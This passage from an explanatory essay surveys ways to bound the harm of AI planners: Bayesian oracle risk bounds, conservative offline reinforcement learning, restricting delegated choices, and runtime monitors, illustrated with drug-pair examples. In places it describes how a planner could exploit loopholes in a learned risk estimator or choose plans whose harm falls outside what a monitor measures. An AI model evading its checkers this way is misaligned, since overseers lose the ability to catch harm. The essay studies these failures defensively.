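When traps were common, the worst-case agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right estimate and far better than one with the wrong estimate. When traps were rare, it lost as many points as it would have by choosing the poorer machine 99 times. Considering the worst case helped only because the agent's designers had included the trap among its possible worlds.

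### A bound that improves with evidence

A guarantee over a fixed set of possible worlds never becomes less conservative, however much people learn. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved a bound in which evidence rules out theories of the world. The paper was part of the work that led to the Scientist AI proposal.

Each theory i starts with a prior weight P(i), and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrive. The checker ranks the theories by their current weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let K be the set it keeps. If α < δ · P(true theory), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

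P(harm | plan, true theory) ≤ max over i in K of P(harm | plan, i)

for every plan at every time. The planner can therefore wait, study the data and choose its plan last, and the bound still holds.

The proof bounds how far the true theory's weight can fall. Misleading data can reduce this weight, but its reciprocal does not rise on average, so the chance that the weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If the weight stays above that level, it also stays above α. Since all the weights add up to 1, the true theory then always has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of any set of theories, so the checker never discards it.

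Suppose the true theory starts with a weight of 1% and people want 95% confidence. Then α must be below 0.0005, so a theory with a weight of 0.2% stays in K. If a pair of drugs has a 30% chance of causing kidney damage under that theory and no chance under the others, the weighted average risk is 0.06%, but the checker uses 30% as the risk.

If the true theory has no prior weight, no value of α satisfies the condition, so the bound gives no guarantee. This would happen if none of the theories included the interaction between the two drugs. Every theory in K would then give the pair a risk of zero, and the checker would approve it.

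Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so 95% confidence required α to be below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the checker rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but rewards were low. When α was large, explosions were frequent and the checker usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions. At intermediate values, the checker did about as well as one that averaged over the theories.

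The bound helps with one difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge. One theory might predict whether harm occurs, and another might predict whether somebody records it. Evidence can't distinguish them while the records are correct, but K contains both if α is small enough. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the true theory, the checker can then reject a plan to do so before tampering has ever been tried.

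A real checker would have to estimate the weights and the worst theory with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues ask how developers could ensure that the planner has not learned "to find loopholes in the risk estimator". This gap is serious because a network that is accurate only on average could again give the planner errors to exploit, even though the exact calculation has a uniform bound.

### Avoiding what the data do not cover

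In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns only from existing records, so it can't correct a model's errors by trying things out. Two methods from 2020 made planners avoid situations where such errors are likely. MOReL trains several models and treats situations where they disagree as a dead end with a very low reward. MOPO subtracts from the predicted reward a penalty that grows with the model's estimated error. In Ross and Bagnell's terms, this deals with the ratio c, because the planner no longer favors policies that go where data are scarce. The ratio c′ for the competing policy remains a problem, since the planner still can't find a good policy in a region without data.

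*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes newer methods that retain every model consistent with the data and accept a new policy only if it improves on the current one under all of them. These methods need a lot of data and don't scale to large problems. Researchers have proved similar results for deep learning, but Delgrange notes that these don't yet come with practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions.

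In one of Delgrange's examples, a delivery robot has learned its way around a warehouse mostly by using the main corridor. It then finds a shortcut that the model predicts is safe, but the model has no data on the forklifts that drive there. If the verifier marks the shortcut as uncertified, the robot avoids it. This works even if nobody knows about the forklifts, because it only requires knowing that the robot has rarely used the shortcut.

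This caution protects against unknown dangers in unfamiliar places, but not against harms that the records never measured. Suppose thousands of patients have taken a pair of drugs in trials that did not test their kidneys. Models trained on those trials may all predict the recorded results well and agree with each other. The estimated error would then be small, even though all the models miss the same kidney damage.

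### What caution costs

Suppose researchers have thoroughly tested 5% of the 499,500 drug pairs, and the checker rejects every untested pair. It then rejects 95% of the pairs, or about 474,500. If the harmful pairs are spread evenly, about 475 of those are harmful, so the checker rejects roughly 1,000 harmless pairs for every harmful one.

How much patients lose depends on whether one pair can replace another. If all the pairs treated the same disease, the best of the 25,000 tested pairs would probably be nearly as good as the best of all the pairs. But if each disease had only 100 possible pairs, researchers would have tested about five for a typical disease and none for some. The best of five would on average rank about 17th out of the hundred.

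Knowledge of causes can reduce this loss. Suppose biologists could show that a pair is harmless to the kidneys if neither drug reaches them, and tests of each of the 1,000 drugs showed that 600 never do. The checker could then approve all 179,700 pairs of those 600 drugs, which is 36% of all pairs. But the rule would be wrong if a drug could damage the kidneys without reaching them, for example by lowering blood pressure.

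Ryan Greenblatt doubts that conservatism helps much. Returning to Roger's example of unknown software flaws, he argued that if the checking model can't tell safe code from code with a zero-day, a conservative check has to reject both, and nobody could run any code. He had a similar objection to keeping many models: "If we're conservative over a million models, how will we ever do anything?"

Joar Skalse replied that people can be sure of partial claims without trusting any complete model. Nobody can guess the floor plan of a randomly chosen building, but it almost certainly has a door and a roof. If the specification depends only on such features, a million models may all give the same answer. For example, every plausible model of a computer without a network connection might rule out a program sending email from it. The models would still differ on whether a particular program has an undiscovered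 flaw, so Skalse's reply does not help when the specification depends on that.

Ammann argues that a model must be accurate but need not be exact, as in the virus example, and that people can combine many narrow applications to cover a wide range of uses. Ammann considers electricity grids and supply chains suitable applications, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do. This narrows the disagreement with Greenblatt, whose objection is strongest where safe and unsafe plans differ only in details that the model leaves out.

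Containment avoids part of Greenblatt's problem because it doesn't require anyone to tell good code from bad. Moon and Varshney's software can accept any request from the AI and block the forbidden effects, provided the computer it runs on has no flaw that lets the AI bypass the software.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes that a monitor that lets nothing through makes a neural network safe but performs badly. Any plan checker can be made safe in the same way, so a claim that a checker is safe means little without a figure for how many good plans it approves.

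### When reality is outside the set

A large set of models can still omit the real world if all its members share a mistake. For example, Layzell's circuits worked by picking up radio signals from nearby PCs. Suppose an engineer builds a million models of such a circuit, covering every plausible transistor strength and stray capacitance. If none of them includes an outside radio signal, none can reproduce what the circuit did, and adding more capacitance values would not help.

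The engineer could do better by assuming a limit on the size of outside effects instead of listing their causes. Each model might allow any disturbance of up to 10 millivolts at every point in the circuit. That would cover the PCs and the soldering iron even if nobody had thought of them, as long as their effects stayed within the limit. Engineers can often justify such a limit by shielding the circuit.

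The method works less well for drugs, because there is often no small limit on what an unknown interaction can do. If the model assumes that any untested pair could cause complete kidney failure, the checker rejects every such pair. If it assumes a loss of at most 10% of kidney function, somebody has to explain why a larger loss is impossible. The model also needs a variable for each kind of harm, because a set that includes every possible effect on the kidneys does not cover harm to the liver.

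### Permitting fewer plans

People can also limit which acceptable plans the planner may choose. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Armstrong and Vickers (2010) studied a principal who lets a better-informed agent choose a project. The principal can verify the chosen project's features but doesn't know what other projects were available.

Their example is a regulator who approves company mergers. Suppose one merger would bring the company a profit of 10 and cost consumers 2, for a total gain of 8. Another would bring a profit of 6 and give consumers 5, for a total of 11. If the regulator approves any merger with a positive total, the company proposes the first because it is more profitable. If the regulator approves only mergers that don't hurt consumers, the company has to propose the second. But if the second isn't available, the stricter rule blocks the first and its total gain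 of 8. With these numbers, the stricter rule is better on average if the second merger is available more than 73% of the time.

Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in an earlier version of *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, proved that the principal should forbid some good projects whenever the agent may have more than one to choose from. The more the agent gains from a project, the further the project should have to exceed the minimum for being good. Under certain conditions, the principal should also permit a smaller share of projects when the agent has more of them. This suggests that a planner that can invent many plans should face stricter rules, even if each plan would be acceptable by itself.

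These results assume that the principal can see how good the chosen project is. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) reviews later work that tests this assumption. If the principal can verify a proposal's value and knows how likely different values are, it can set a simple minimum standard and get, on average, at least half of what it would get by seeing every option. If it can't verify the value, no rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of that amount. The harmful drug pairs are closer to the second case, because the missing interaction hides part of their harm.

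The principal may not even know which situations are likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for rules that limit the average loss in every situation. Suppose the right dose of a drug is somewhere between 0 and 1, and only the planner knows where, but the planner always wants a dose 0.5 higher. The loss is the square of the error. The best rule without randomness has a worst-case loss of 0.25, which the principal can achieve either by letting the planner choose or by always giving a dose of 0.5. If the principal instead randomizes, setting the dose at 0.25 a third of the time and otherwise letting the planner choose between 0.5 and 1, the worst average loss falls to about 0.19. The best rule in the paper reduces it to about 0.17.

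This guarantee doesn't require knowing which doses are likely to be right, but it requires a limit on how far the planner's preferences differ from the principal's. It also holds only on average over the random choice of rule. If a dose 0.5 too high were fatal, the principal would want to exclude it every time, but the random choice excludes it only a third of the time.

### Stopping when the model is wrong

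If people can't be sure that M contains the real world, they can watch for signs that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model's predictions while the planner's policy is running. If the two conflict, the monitor switches the system off or hands control to a simpler backup. A self-driving car needs a backup because switching off its controller while it is moving would be dangerous.

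This works well when early errors do little damage. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation used three extra springs instead of a detailed model of the bat's soft rubber, and nobody proved a limit on the error this introduced. If the ball didn't behave as predicted, a monitor could switch to another controller, and the robot might lose a point.

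Ammann also describes a design called the black-box simplex, in which a capable controller runs the system for as long as a more cautious one could still bring it back to safety. The verifier only has to look a few steps ahead, rather than check the capable controller's whole plan, and switch to the cautious controller while it can still recover the system.

But the verifier uses the checking model to decide which states are recoverable. In the drug example, the backup is to stop the treatment. A model without the kidney interaction predicts that every patient would be well after stopping, so the verifier would not switch to the backup. The claim that a patient can recover needs the same support as the claim that the drugs are safe.

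A monitor can detect an error too late to prevent the harm. Suppose 100 patients a day start taking a harmful pair of drugs. The damage becomes permanent after 20 days, but blood tests show it only after 60. When the first abnormal result arrives, about 6,000 patients have started the treatment and about 4,000 have permanent damage. Stopping at once protects only the other 2,000. Doctors could instead treat ten patients first and wait 60 days, which would limit the harm to those ten. But if the pair harmed only one patient in 1,000, there would be a 99% chance that none of the ten showed any damage.

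Skalse suggested a monitor for his chess example too. It would stop the AI if the learned rules made a wrong prediction. If those rules leave out en passant, the first wrong prediction comes when the opponent makes the capture. By then the AI has lost the pawn, and stopping is too late if the game depended on it.

A more conservative model can also make a monitor less sensitive. If a model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50, a reading of 40 does not contradict it. If a more exact model predicted 20, the same reading would show that something was wrong. Developers could use the conservative model to approve plans and the exact one to detect problems. Neither would help with a quantity that nobody measures, and a planner that knew what the monitor measured could choose a plan whose harm appeared in something it didn't measure.
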